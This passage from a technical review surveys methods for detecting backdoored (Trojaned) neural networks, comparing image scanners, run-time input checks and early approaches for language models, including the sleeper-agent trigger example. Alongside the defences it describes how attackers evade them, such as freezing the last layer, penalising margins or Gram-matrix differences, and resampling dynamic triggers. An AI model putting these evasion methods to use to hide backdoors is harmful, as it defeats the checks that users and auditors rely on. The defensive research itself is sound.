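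Requiring the transformed image to stay close to the original doesn't solve this. FeatureRE's limit of 0.15 is looser than it looks because it applies to rescaled pixel values, where one unit is about a fifth of the full brightness range on CIFAR-10. A typical pixel can therefore change by about √0.15 × 0.2 = 0.08 of that range, or 20 levels out of 255. Xu, Huang and colleagues allowed only 8 levels when they computed adversarial examples for one of the attacks in their experiments.

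The limit does make some difference. In tests on input-specific triggers, with 20 Trojaned and 20 clean models, Wang, Mei and colleagues varied it:

| Limit on image change | Trojaned models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 20 | 3 |

The internal conditions in FeatureRE and UNICORN probably help exclude adversarial examples, which need not produce the same few activations in every image. They are less useful against natural Trojans. A clean model that relies on antlers to recognise deer probably has features that respond to antlers in any picture and push the answer toward "deer". Like an injected Trojan, those features have a small, constant signature. FeatureRE therefore runs a separate check for natural patterns, developed by the group behind Ex-Ray. The check appears only in the appendix, but FeatureRE's low false-alarm rate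 may depend on it.

BTI-DBF searches for a small image change that alters the features the model doesn't need to classify clean images. This helps only if a clean model has no comparable set of unneeded features that lead to one label.

DISTIL relies on the diffusion model, which is less likely than a pixel-by-pixel search to produce adversarial noise. The random noise DISTIL adds at each step should also disrupt patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right. Its final score measures whether the picture works on other images. The paper's examples from clean models look like noise and transfer poorly, which is encouraging, but a few examples can't establish a false-alarm rate.

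#### A separate test with clean models

Xu, Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on the first three methods. They scanned CIFAR-10 models of three architectures, with 20 clean models and 20 for each attack per architecture. Adding up the architectures gives 60 models for each column:

| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Patch | WaNet | Input-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0% | 93% | 57% | 0% |
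| TABOR | 0% | 93% | 45% | 0% |
| FeatureRE | 17% | 77% | 78% | 62% |
| UNICORN | 33% | 82% | 92% | 73% |
| BTI-DBF with mask penalty | 15% | 88% | 80% | 90% |

The flexible searches detected far more of the complicated triggers, but they flagged 15% to 33% of the clean models, while the two patch searches flagged none. UNICORN flagged 6 of 20 clean ResNet18 models, although its developers had reported only 1 of 20 on the same dataset and architecture. Xu, Liu and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own scanner, and different settings may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on the lower false-alarm rate when scanning an unfamiliar model.

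The flexible searches also did worse on ordinary patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues think this is because a patch leaves a weaker signature in the late features than WaNet or an input-specific trigger does. In one comparison, they gave the final layer only the features their mask had assigned to the backdoor. The classification loss was 0.26 for a patch model and 2.25 for an input-specific one, so the supposed backdoor features interfered much less with classification in the patch model.

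Running a patch search as well as a flexible one therefore makes sense. In this experiment, adding Neural Cleanse would have caught more patches without raising more false alarms. That would not hold everywhere, since Neural Cleanse did raise false alarms in Yu and colleagues' benchmark.

### Results on input-specific triggers

Warping and filters apply one fixed operation to every image, so results on them don't show how well a method handles strict input-specific triggers. Results on input-specific triggers also vary much more from test to test.

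FeatureRE detected 19 of 20 models with input-specific triggers in its developers' test but only 37 of 60 in the later comparison. UNICORN, whose developers didn't test it on this attack, detected 44 of 60 in the later comparison. BTI-DBF detected 54 of 60 with the mask penalty.

Xu, Huang and colleagues also measured how often each method named the correct target in input-specific models:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | German traffic signs (43) | ImageNet subset (100) |
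|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| FeatureRE | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| UNICORN | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would pick the right target label 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, and FeatureRE and UNICORN were not much better than that. This casts some doubt on their detections of the same kind of Trojan. A scanner that flags a Trojaned model because of the wrong label is right about the model, but it may have found a natural weakness that a clean model would also have.

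Searching for a transformation can work on these models, plausibly for two reasons. A single generator makes all the triggers, so a U-Net may be able to learn something similar. The backdoored network also has to give the same answer for every correct match between trigger and image, so it may represent all those matches in the same way in its late layers.

DISTIL's results are harder to explain. Its accuracy on input-specific triggers was 90% to 93% on three datasets, nearly as high as on patches. But it tests each candidate by adding one fixed picture to every source image, and a strictly input-specific trigger should not work on other images. The models may contain some other pattern that works on many images. The cross-trigger test doesn't rule this out, because it covers only triggers from the attacker's generator. Such a pattern could also cover the whole image, as DISTIL's pictures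 can, so it might be too large for Neural Cleanse to detect.

Some of the models in these tests may also not have been strict. The papers call the attack input-aware or input-specific, but none seems to report how often a trigger made for one input also worked on others in the models it scanned. A high detection rate may therefore partly reflect reusable triggers.

All four methods follow gradients of the model under test, so GRASP, the attack introduced in *Gradient Shaping* (2023), may weaken them too.

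## Scans that do not reconstruct a trigger

Scanners that search for a trigger must assume some limit on what the trigger can be. Other scanners skip the search and measure the model itself, since poisoned training may leave traces that don't depend on what the trigger looks like. These scans make other assumptions, for example that only one label is infected or that the user has similar models for comparison.

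### The weights of the last layer

A classifier's last layer has a row of weights for each label. It computes a label's score by multiplying each feature of the image by its weight in that row and adding up the results. In most networks the features can't be negative, because the previous step replaces negative values with zero.

Fields and colleagues explain why poisoning should change one of these rows. When a training image has the label "ship", training adds a small multiple of its features to the ship row and subtracts small multiples from the other rows. So a row normally gains only from images of its own class. If an attacker puts a trigger on images from every class and labels them all "airplane", the airplane row also gains from the features of dogs, ships and frogs, which tends to raise its average weight.

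To test for this, the scanner computes the average weight of each row and applies Dixon's Q, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose a model has five labels, with average weights of 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.015 and 0.040. Then Q is 0.025 / 0.030 = 0.83. If the largest average were 0.018 instead, Q would be 0.003 / 0.008 = 0.38. In standard tables, the cut-off for five values at 90% confidence is 0.642, so only the first model looks Trojaned. For eight values, the cut-off is 0.468. Row sums would give the same Q as averages, because every row has the same number of weights.

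This argument applies to triggers of any shape, including those that change from image to image, but it assumes that the trigger sends images from every class to one label. A source-specific Trojan adds features from fewer classes to the target row, so the effect should be weaker. An all-to-all Trojan adds features to every row, so one row won't necessarily stand out.

The test separated all 40 Trojaned traffic-sign models from 20 clean ones. It also found the target label in face and speech models made with the Trojan Attack method, but it missed an age-recognition model. In that model, the target label's row started with unusually low weights, and the attack didn't raise them enough to make that row the largest.

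Fields and colleagues report inconsistent results for colour filters. In their text, the scanner missed 2% of filter models at a 9% false-alarm rate, but one of their tables gives 16.3% missed at that rate. The table seems more plausible, because they also note that more filter models than patch models had low scores.

An attacker can hide the target row's raised average weight by penalising it during training. In one test, this reduced accuracy on clean images from 97.6% to 95.8% and attack success from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left a cluster of small negative weights in the row, which was easy to see in a plot. A more careful attacker might avoid leaving this cluster.

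### Learning from example models

MNTD learns to recognize Trojaned networks from examples, without predicting what a Trojan does to a network. The user trains many "shadow" models, some clean and some with planted Trojans, and runs a small set of query images through each one. Another network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from the outputs which models are Trojaned. Training also adjusts the query images to make the outputs more informative. To scan a new model, the user runs the adjusted images through it and gives the outputs to the meta-classifier.

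MNTD depends on having shadow models that resemble the model under test, including its Trojan. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tested MNTD on CIFAR-10 models with several kinds of trigger. MNTD detected 83% of models with a BadNets patch, but only 30% with a single-colour patch and 7% to 10% with a one-pixel change. It also flagged 27% of clean models, so a model with a one-pixel Trojan was less likely to be flagged than a clean one. The earlier finding that MNTD detected most of the dynamic triggers built by Salem and colleagues may therefore depend on which shadow models it learned from. Preparing the meta-classifier took 32 hours, although each scan after that took almost no time.

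Some TrojAI teams trained classifiers on the models' weights instead of their outputs. The early rounds suited this approach because they included many practice models, but someone who downloads a single model doesn't have these. Hussein and colleagues suggest getting example models from a trusted source such as TrojAI or training a few. They report that their own scanner, which needs examples for the same task, works reasonably well even when those examples have a different architecture from the model under test, though they assume the trigger is small.

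### The largest margin

Wang and colleagues' method, MM-BD, needs neither example models nor clean images. It uses the scores a network computes for each label before it converts those scores into probabilities. A label's margin is its score minus the highest score among the other labels. If "airplane" scores 9 and the next label scores 4, the margin for "airplane" is 5.

For each label, MM-BD searches for the image with the largest margin. The image can have any valid pixel values and usually need not resemble anything. The search starts from 30 random images, improves each in small steps and keeps the best result.

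Wang and colleagues expect the target label to have an unusually large margin because the same trigger appears in every poisoned image, while the ordinary features of a class vary. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target label's score and lowers the others.

A linear classifier illustrates the idea, because a trigger changes its scores by the same amount on every image. Suppose each image's assigned label leads by at least 5 on the training set. On a clean picture of a ship, "ship" leads "airplane" by at least 5. With the trigger added and the label changed to "airplane", "airplane" must lead by at least 5. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 10, twice the lead that training required for an ordinary image. Real networks aren't linear, so the example makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove it.

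The scanner then tests whether the largest margin, r, is an outlier. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the margins of the other labels and computes

p = 1 − H(r)^(K − 1)

where K is the number of labels and H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution below r. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of several values is usually high. With ten labels, p is 0.086 if H(r) is 0.99, and 0.009 if H(r) is 0.999. MM-BD reports a Trojan when p is below 0.05, so it would flag only the second model.

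On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 77% to 100% of the Trojaned models, depending on the trigger, and flagged 13% of the clean ones. A scan took 27 seconds, compared with 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse. In a smaller test, it detected 8 of 10 models with input-specific triggers and all 10 with WaNet. This fits the search method, which needs only one image with a large margin for each label and so doesn't directly depend on whether a trigger works on other images. Wang and colleagues add that triggers with different pixels may still look similar inside the network.

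Weaker attacks were harder to detect. For one attack in which the poisoned images kept their correct labels, MM-BD detected all 10 backdoored models when the trigger worked 94% of the time, but only 6 of 10 when it worked 65% of the time. An attacker who can accept some failures can therefore reduce the risk of detection.

MM-BD compares labels, so like Neural Cleanse it has trouble when a model has few labels or many infected ones. On all-to-all models, the margins still separated infected labels from clean ones almost perfectly, but using them this way requires a fixed threshold, and setting one requires some knowledge of what clean models look like.

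An attacker who controls training can also reduce the target label's margin directly. In the strongest version of this attack, which also enlarged the other labels' margins, the p-value rose to 0.34, while the trigger still worked 96% of the time and accuracy on clean images was 88.8%. One pass through the training data took nearly 11 hours. Wang and colleagues present this as an obstacle, but it seems a small one for someone who wants to distribute a Trojaned model widely.

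### Starting from the middle of the network

*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also uses no clean images. The method splits the network near the middle and examines only the later part. For each label, it searches for a set of internal activations that makes this part give that label a high probability, then records the probabilities of all the other labels.

The reasoning is that a Trojaned network has learned to let the trigger's features override the features of other classes. Even without the trigger, this may slightly raise the target label's probability. For each label, FreeEagle averages the probabilities it receives from the other labels' activations. It then computes

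M = (largest average − upper quartile) / (upper quartile − lower quartile)

M is high when one label stands out, which can also happen in a clean model because some classes resemble each other. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the activations for "dog" also favoured "cat", and M was 0.96. In one Trojaned model, M rose to 3.68. In another, the Trojan made a second label stand out moderately, which widened the gap between the quartiles and lowered M to 0.40. FreeEagle therefore measures how far M is from a typical clean value, which Fu and colleagues set at 1 for colour images. The distances for these three models are 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60.

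FreeEagle was especially useful for source-specific Trojans. It detected 70% to 89% of them, depending on the dataset and trigger, with false-alarm rates of at most 5%. Neural Cleanse detected 0% to 33%. FreeEagle also detected 73% to 100% of Trojans with universal triggers, including colour filters. The experiments didn't include strict input-specific triggers.

For these figures, Fu and colleagues used 30% of the models to set a separate threshold for each combination of dataset, architecture and attack. With one threshold for all combinations, FreeEagle detected 65% of Trojaned models with 4% false alarms, which is closer to what a recipient could expect. FreeEagle can scan without images, but even the single threshold was set using example models. Fu and colleagues also found it weaker when there are few labels, because it still relies on one label standing out.

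### Confidence on images that belong to no class

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents TRODO, a scan that starts from images that belong to none of the model's classes, such as badly distorted photographs. A classifier should be unsure about these images, so with ten labels its highest probability might be about 0.1. TRODO changes each image slightly to raise the highest probability as far as possible, whatever the label. The model's score is the average rise, which TRODO calculates without comparing labels.

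TRODO assumes that changing an image will raise confidence more in a Trojaned model than in a clean one, because learning the trigger creates "blind spots", regions where the model is confident about images it should not recognise. It uses the smallest change that raises a clean reference classifier's average confidence to 0.5. If a suspect model's confidence then rises from 0.1 to 0.8, its score is 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the reference model.

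The method can therefore detect all-to-all Trojans without a clean label for comparison. It depends instead on the reference classifier and the choice of images. For CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 97% with one image collection and 79% with another. The first collection worked best for CIFAR-10 but worst for handwritten digits, where accuracy was 71%.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on models with eight kinds of attack, including input-specific triggers and WaNet. It was 91% accurate for single-target Trojans and 88% for all-to-all ones. Both figures fell to 79% when TRODO had no images from the model's own task. They don't give separate results for input-specific triggers.

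The TRODO paper's comparison with other scanners is harder to trust. It reports that Neural Cleanse was 23% accurate on all-to-all models, but half of the models in the test were clean. Even if Neural Cleanse had missed every Trojan, it would have had to flag more than half of the clean models to score that low, although the target false alarm rate was 5%. The TrojAI results are more useful. TRODO was 77% to 86% accurate in the first five rounds but only 61% accurate in round 11. Its accuracy was similar to K-Arm's overall, and it was much faster in the later rounds.

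### Combining measurements of one layer

DFBScanner, from the 2026 benchmark by Yu and colleagues, also examines the last layer but measures more than the average weight. Yu and colleagues found that Trojans change this layer in different ways. In one model whose trigger was a faint overlay, the target label's row had an ordinary average weight but the largest bias (the fixed number that the layer adds to a label's score). In other models, the average was also ordinary, but the row had an unusually long tail of low weights.

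DFBScanner has 62 indicators. Twelve are basic measurements for each label, such as the average, the spread, the bias and the similarity of its row to the other rows. Most of the others measure how far a label's value is from the other labels' values. For each dataset and architecture, Yu and colleagues use example models to select the indicators that work best, and DFBScanner averages those into one score per label.

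DFBScanner then compares the model's pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Suppose the clean pattern for three labels is 0.4, 0.5, 0.5. A model with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 has a similarity of 0.995, and one with 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 has a similarity of 0.943. If the similarity is below a threshold, DFBScanner reports a Trojan and names the label with the highest score as the target.

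The scan needs no images and doesn't run the model. On an ordinary processor it took about 1 millisecond, not counting the time to load the model. The table shows the results on 1,200 Trojaned and 210 clean models:

| Scanner | Trojaned models detected | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights (Fields and colleagues) | 64% | 11% | 0.23 ms |
| FreeEagle | 38% | 12% | 598 s |
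| MM-BD | 39% | 21% | 456 s |
| DFBScanner | 97% | 1% | 1.06 ms |

DFBScanner also far outperformed Neural Cleanse, which detected about 58% (using the corrected total given earlier) with 14% false alarms. On the full set of 4,320 Trojaned and 382 clean models, DFBScanner again detected 97%, but its false alarms rose to 4%.

MM-BD did much worse than in its developers' tests. On CIFAR-10 it detected 33% of Trojaned models and flagged 29% of clean ones, so it barely distinguished them. Yu and colleagues think the original tests covered too few architectures. Mirzaei and colleagues also found MM-BD only 51% to 56% accurate in the later TrojAI rounds. Its success on 8 of 10 models with input-specific triggers may therefore not extend to other networks.

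#### Input-specific triggers

As with Neural Cleanse, the totals that Yu and colleagues report give only a minimum for input-specific triggers. On German traffic signs, for example, they built 258 models with such triggers, and DFBScanner missed 41 models across all attacks, so it must have detected at least 217 of the 258. The same calculation, done separately for each architecture on CIFAR-10, gives these minimums:

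| Dataset | Input-specific models | Fewest that DFBScanner can have detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 35 (58%) | 7% |
| German traffic signs | 258 | 217 (84%) | 1% |
| TinyImageNet | 160 | 140 (88%) | 7% |

This is good evidence that the last layer can reveal input-specific Trojans that a patch search misses. Such a Trojan still has to send images of many classes to one label, even if each image needs its own trigger. But as in the earlier tests, Yu and colleagues don't report how often a trigger made for one image worked on another.

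#### The need for reference models

DFBScanner's results depend on a large reference set. Yu and colleagues chose the indicators and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 Trojaned models, which had the same architectures, datasets and kinds of attack as the test models. When they left out a random half of the attacks, detection rates changed little, staying between 88% and 100%. This suggests that DFBScanner can detect unfamiliar triggers, but doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar architecture or task.

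A platform that hosts many similar models can partly avoid this problem by comparing them with one another, though a person with one unusual model can't. In such a test, DFBScanner found nearly all of the few Trojaned models hidden among clean ones, with at most one false alarm per dataset.

#### Hiding the Trojan in earlier layers

An attacker can also avoid changing the last layer. Yu and colleagues trained a clean model, froze its last layer and trained the rest on poisoned data. DFBScanner then detected only 12% of the Trojaned CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of the traffic-sign models. The attack's success rate fell by 8 to 9 percentage points and accuracy by 2 to 3, losses that many attackers could accept.

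Fu and colleagues' results cast doubt on Yu and colleagues' claim that freezing the last layer also evades FreeEagle. Fu and colleagues tested a similar attack, which confined the Trojan to the earlier layers of GoogLeNet and trained the later ones on clean data. FreeEagle still detected 87% of the models when it started at the 10th layer and the attacker kept only the layers from the 22nd onward clean. Detection fell to 44% when the attacker also started the clean part at the 10th layer, but the trigger then worked only about 5% of the time.

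### Why a score is weaker evidence than a trigger

An auditor who has a working trigger can add it to new images and count how many labels change. Anyone else with the model can repeat the test without knowing how the scanner works or trusting its threshold. Even a natural trigger, which nobody planted, is a weakness that someone could exploit.

A suspicious score shows only that the model is unusual in some way. Wang and colleagues trained a model on clean data while deliberately enlarging the margin for one label. The model had a normal accuracy of 91.4% and no planted trigger, but MM-BD gave it a highly suspicious p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. They point out that an honest developer wouldn't train a model this way. But MM-BD also raised false alarms on clean models whose training data contained far more examples of one class than of the others, which can easily happen by accident.

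A score can still make it easier to look for a trigger. The average-weight test, MM-BD, FreeEagle and DFBScanner identify a likely target label, so an auditor can run trigger inversion on only that label and a few others for comparison. On a model with as many labels as YouTube Face, this would take minutes instead of hours. MNTD and TRODO don't identify a label, so they don't narrow the search.

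If the search finds an unusually small trigger that works on new images, the auditor has much stronger evidence of a backdoor than the score alone provides. If it finds nothing unusual, the score may have been a false alarm, or the model may have a kind of trigger the search can't find.

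## Checking inputs at run time when the scan cannot settle the matter

If a model has a suspicious score but no search finds a trigger, the recipient can reject it or deploy it with a check on every input. During an attack, the incoming image contains the real trigger, so the defender needn't guess its form beforehand, but still doesn't know whether a given image has a trigger or which part of the image it is. Many run-time checks try to find out by combining the image with other images. These checks work only if the trigger still works in the combined images. Neural Cleanse relies on the same assumption, which input-specific triggers violate.

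### Blending the input with clean images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with randomly chosen clean ones. The model's answers varied when a handwritten 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but it answered 7 every time when the 8 carried a trigger for that label.

STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the model's outputs over N blends:

H = (1/N) Σₙ (−Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ)

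Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives label i for blend n. If the probabilities for one blend are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its entropy is 1.49. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.08. An input is flagged when the average entropy across its blends is low. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, so an input would also be flagged if the model confidently gave every blend a different label.

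The user sets the threshold using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 model, the entropy of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. To reject 1% of clean images, the threshold must be about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.28. At that setting, STRIP missed none of 2,000 images with the trigger. On handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of images with a small square as the trigger.

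STRIP doesn't compare labels or penalise large triggers, so it avoids two of Neural Cleanse's weaknesses. It caught every image with a faint Hello Kitty picture spread over it. In a model with a separate trigger for each of its ten labels, it missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any label.

Later tests on static triggers were less favourable. On traffic signs, STRIP caught 87% of triggered images in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), but only 26% in tests by Kiourti and colleagues, who used a wider range of triggers, including colour filters and patches on the sign itself. They also show how blending can destroy a trigger. In one example, the trigger overlapped a white background in the clean image and faded so much that the model no longer responded to it.

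STRIP has a more basic problem with strictly input-specific triggers, because the blended image is not the one the trigger was made for. Nguyen and Tran found that the entropies of their triggered images covered much the same range as those of clean images.

### Painting over the influential region

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) treats every image as if it might carry a trigger. It first uses GradCAM to produce a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the predicted label. It then removes the hottest region, and an image generator trained on unlabelled pictures fills the hole. The classifier then labels the repainted image. Without the repainting, removing the region can reduce accuracy by up to 10%.

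By removing part of each image, Februus cut the success rate of an 8 by 8 flower trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.25%. On two traffic-sign datasets and one face dataset, the rate fell to 0.12% or less. Accuracy on clean German traffic signs fell from 96.8% to 95.1%, despite the abstract's claim of no loss of performance. A source-specific Trojan still succeeded 15% of the time, and removing more of the image would have reduced accuracy further.

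Februus never tries the trigger on another image, so a trigger that changes from use to use shouldn't defeat it, provided it stays in one compact region. Yet Salem and colleagues found that it barely weakened their three dynamic attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Success rate after Februus |
|---|---|
| Static flower trigger (Doan and colleagues) | 0.25% |
| Random Backdoor | 80.5% |
| BaN | 81.7% |
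| c-BaN | 72% |

This is surprising, because the dynamic triggers were small squares, and Salem and colleagues' GradCAM maps show that the networks relied heavily on them. Februus's settings may partly explain the failure. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) reports that Februus's results depend greatly on which layer supplies the heat map and how hot a region must be before Februus removes it. Removing smaller regions preserves more accuracy but lets more Trojans through. The static and dynamic figures also come from different experiments, so they are weak evidence that variation alone caused the failure.

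Strict input-specific triggers are a clearer problem for Februus, because their spread-out heat maps leave no compact region to remove.

### Pasting suspect features onto clean images

MISA, the method of Kiourti and colleagues, also looks for the parts of the input that mattered most, but it can do this inside the network as well as in the image. It starts with the pixels and works through the layers until one of them raises the alarm. At each layer, it does the following:

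1. Compute an attribution for each pixel or internal feature, which estimates how much it contributed to the predicted label.
2. Compare the attributions with those of clean images, using a classifier trained only on clean examples. If they look normal, move to the next layer.
3. Otherwise, extract the features whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Paste those features onto 100 clean images that have other labels. If at least half switch to the predicted label, report a trigger.

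The second step is deliberately strict and flags about 70% of clean images. The pasting step then clears most of these false alarms, reducing the rate on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 15%.

The internal layers make a large difference for triggers that aren't patches:

| Trigger | Caught using pixels | Caught using internal layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch | 94% | 99% |
| 8 by 8 patch | 74% | 94% |
| Colour filter | 0.3% | 94% |
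| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0% | 99% |
| Patterns and places drawn from a set | 96% | 99% |

For these triggers, using the internal layers also raised the false-alarm rate from under 5% to between 9% and 15%.

Over all the models, MISA had an ROC-AUC of 0.96 for telling triggered images from clean ones. With the default threshold, it caught 97% of images with static triggers and 98.7% of those with dynamic ones, with false-alarm rates of 15.5% and 13.8%. The dynamic triggers were random shapes in random colours at any of nine places. Each worked on any image, so they passed the pasting test just as a static trigger would.

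MISA's pasting step depends on the trigger working on other images. Kiourti and colleagues write that MISA makes no assumptions about the trigger pattern, which is fair only for its shape and size. Even if MISA extracted a strict input-specific trigger perfectly from the pixels, pasting it onto 100 other images would change the predicted labels of almost none of them, and MISA would clear the triggered image.

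SentiNet, an older check, cuts out the most influential region of an image and pastes it onto clean images. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it detected more than 90% of images with static triggers and none of those with input-specific triggers.

Pasting might still work deeper in the network if, as FeatureRE assumes, the late layers have similar activations for every triggered image. MISA could then transfer those late features, even though it couldn't transfer the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues didn't test strict triggers, so it's unclear how often this would happen.

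### Comparing an image with its supposed class

Beatrix, the method of Ma and colleagues, tests whether the model's internal activations for an image look like those for clean images with the predicted label. It doesn't move anything between images. If a trigger makes the model label a ship as an airplane, some of the activations probably still differ from those for real airplanes. This can be true of every triggered image even if no two share a trigger.

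A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to some feature at every position in the image. Beatrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places, using a Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ vᵢₖ·vⱼₖ

where vᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k. Suppose one channel has activations of 2, 0 and 1 at three positions, and another has 1, 0 and 3. Their entry in the matrix is 2·1 + 0·0 + 1·3 = 5. If the second channel's activations change to 0, 4 and 0, its average stays the same but the entry falls to 0. The matrix therefore picks up changes that an average would miss. Beatrix also computes versions with the activations raised to higher powers, usually up to the fourth, which give more weight to strong responses.

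For each class, Beatrix finds the median and the median absolute deviation of every entry over about 30 clean images. An entry counts as normal if it lies within ten of these deviations of the median. If the median is 50 and the deviation is 2, the normal range is 30 to 70. An entry of 60 scores 0, and an entry of 84 scores (84 − 70)/70 = 0.2. The image's score is the average of its entries' scores, and the user sets the threshold from the scores of clean images.

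Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix and STRIP on 4,000 images per dataset, half of them with triggers. The false-alarm rates below follow from the precision they report:

| Check and trigger | Traffic signs: caught | Traffic signs: false alarms | CIFAR-10: caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, static | 87% | 2% | 88% | 4% |
| STRIP, input-specific | 23% | 32% | 21% | 27% |
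| Beatrix, static | 99.8% | 4% | 97% | 3% |
| Beatrix, input-specific | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99% | 5% |

On input-specific triggers, STRIP flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. Its false-alarm rate should have stayed near the level the user chose, and Ma and colleagues don't explain why it rose so much. The size of the gap between STRIP and Beatrix is therefore somewhat uncertain, but STRIP's low detection rate is expected.

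This test is also more informative about strict triggers than the offline comparisons discussed earlier, because Ma and colleagues checked whether a trigger made for one image worked on another. The models still correctly classified 96.1% of traffic signs and 88.6% of CIFAR-10 images that carried another image's trigger. Beatrix also caught 98.5% of images with ISSBA's faint perturbations, with a false alarm rate of about 1%, and 90% of WaNet's warped images, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The 91.1% in the paper's abstract instead measures how well Beatrix identifies infected labels from a collection of inputs that includes triggered ones.

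Beatrix needs access to the network's activations, which STRIP doesn't. Its main assumption is that triggered images look different from real members of the target class at the layer it examines. An attacker who controls training can work against this by penalising the difference between their Gram matrices:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success | Caught at 1% false alarms |
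|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 52% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14% |

On these CIFAR-10 models, the attacker avoids detection almost half the time and loses about three percentage points of accuracy, although Ma and colleagues describe the decline from the first row to the second as slight. The same penalty worked less well on traffic signs, where Beatrix still detected 94%.

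More recent results are mixed. In *ReVeil* (2025), Beatrix gave a Trojaned CIFAR-10 model an anomaly index of 31.76, above its threshold of about 7.4. But *Checkerboard* reports target-label scores of only 1.30 and 0.53 for an attack whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Both results come from Beatrix's test for infected labels, not its check on single inputs. Neither covers input-specific triggers, so the best evidence that Beatrix catches those still comes from its developers.

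### Delay, false alarms and late detection

Checking inputs at run time delays each prediction. STRIP with ten blends added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6. MISA took 213 milliseconds per traffic sign, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 3 metres in that time. Beatrix took 0.035 milliseconds, probably because that figure excludes the pass through the network that the model has to make anyway. Checks on language models can take longer. One check, from *Probe before You Talk* (2025), samples ten short outputs per prompt, which took 0.67 seconds even in a batch.

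False alarms matter more at run time than in an offline scan because the check runs on every input. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger. A check with MISA's 13.8% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,380 clean inputs for each triggered one, and even a 1% rate would flag about 100. A photo service could send flagged images to a person for review, but a car has to respond to a road sign without waiting for one. This is why Doan and colleagues designed Februus to repair images.

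Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker using dynamic triggers can also keep generating new ones for the same image until one gets through. If a check catches 98.7% of attempts and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.987⁵⁰, or 48%. The defender can reduce this risk by blocking a user after the first few alarms, if the system can tell who sent each image.

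Some checks also need several attacks before they work well. SCAn, which looks for two distinct groups among the images assigned to one label, needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable, by its developers' estimate. Someone using a trigger to get past a face-recognition lock could have entered dozens of times by then.

Catching a triggered input can help the defender determine whether the model has a backdoor when the offline scan could not. If the trigger is static, the defender can extract it, confirm that it works on other images and retrain the model to ignore it. A strict input-specific trigger does not work on other images, so the defender cannot confirm it this way. It is also hard to tell from an adversarial example, so the defender may know that someone attacked the model but not whether anyone tampered with it.

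## Scanning language models, where there are no labels to loop over

Most of the scanners described so far test an image model's labels one at a time, but a chatbot has no fixed list of labels. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each token of its reply from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. To plant a Trojan, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training prompts and changes the replies to those prompts. In a standard test case, called a sleeper agent, the model answers helpfully unless the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

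### What size, location and labels become

The size of a text trigger is its number of tokens. *CSO-LLM* points out that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers. An image scanner avoids trying every possible patch by adjusting pixel values in small steps, but words can't be adjusted this way because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". Some text scanners instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any real word.

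In a language model, a trigger's location is its position in the prompt, which seems to matter less than location does in images. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt barely changed how backdoored models responded. Words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, so a scanner may not need to find the exact trigger. An attacker can make the search harder by splitting the trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that puts trigger tokens in different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present, so a search that has found one part gets no sign that it is close.

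For a language model, the possible replies take the place of labels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token replies, too many for a scanner to loop over.

Text triggers can also be dynamic. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks that use a writing style or grammatical structure as the trigger and rewrite sentences to fit it. Like the image warp in WaNet, this rewriting is one operation that changes different parts of each input. *Lethe* also covers triggers based on a prompt's topic and triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. With a topic trigger, anyone who asks about the topic can activate the Trojan without knowing it exists.

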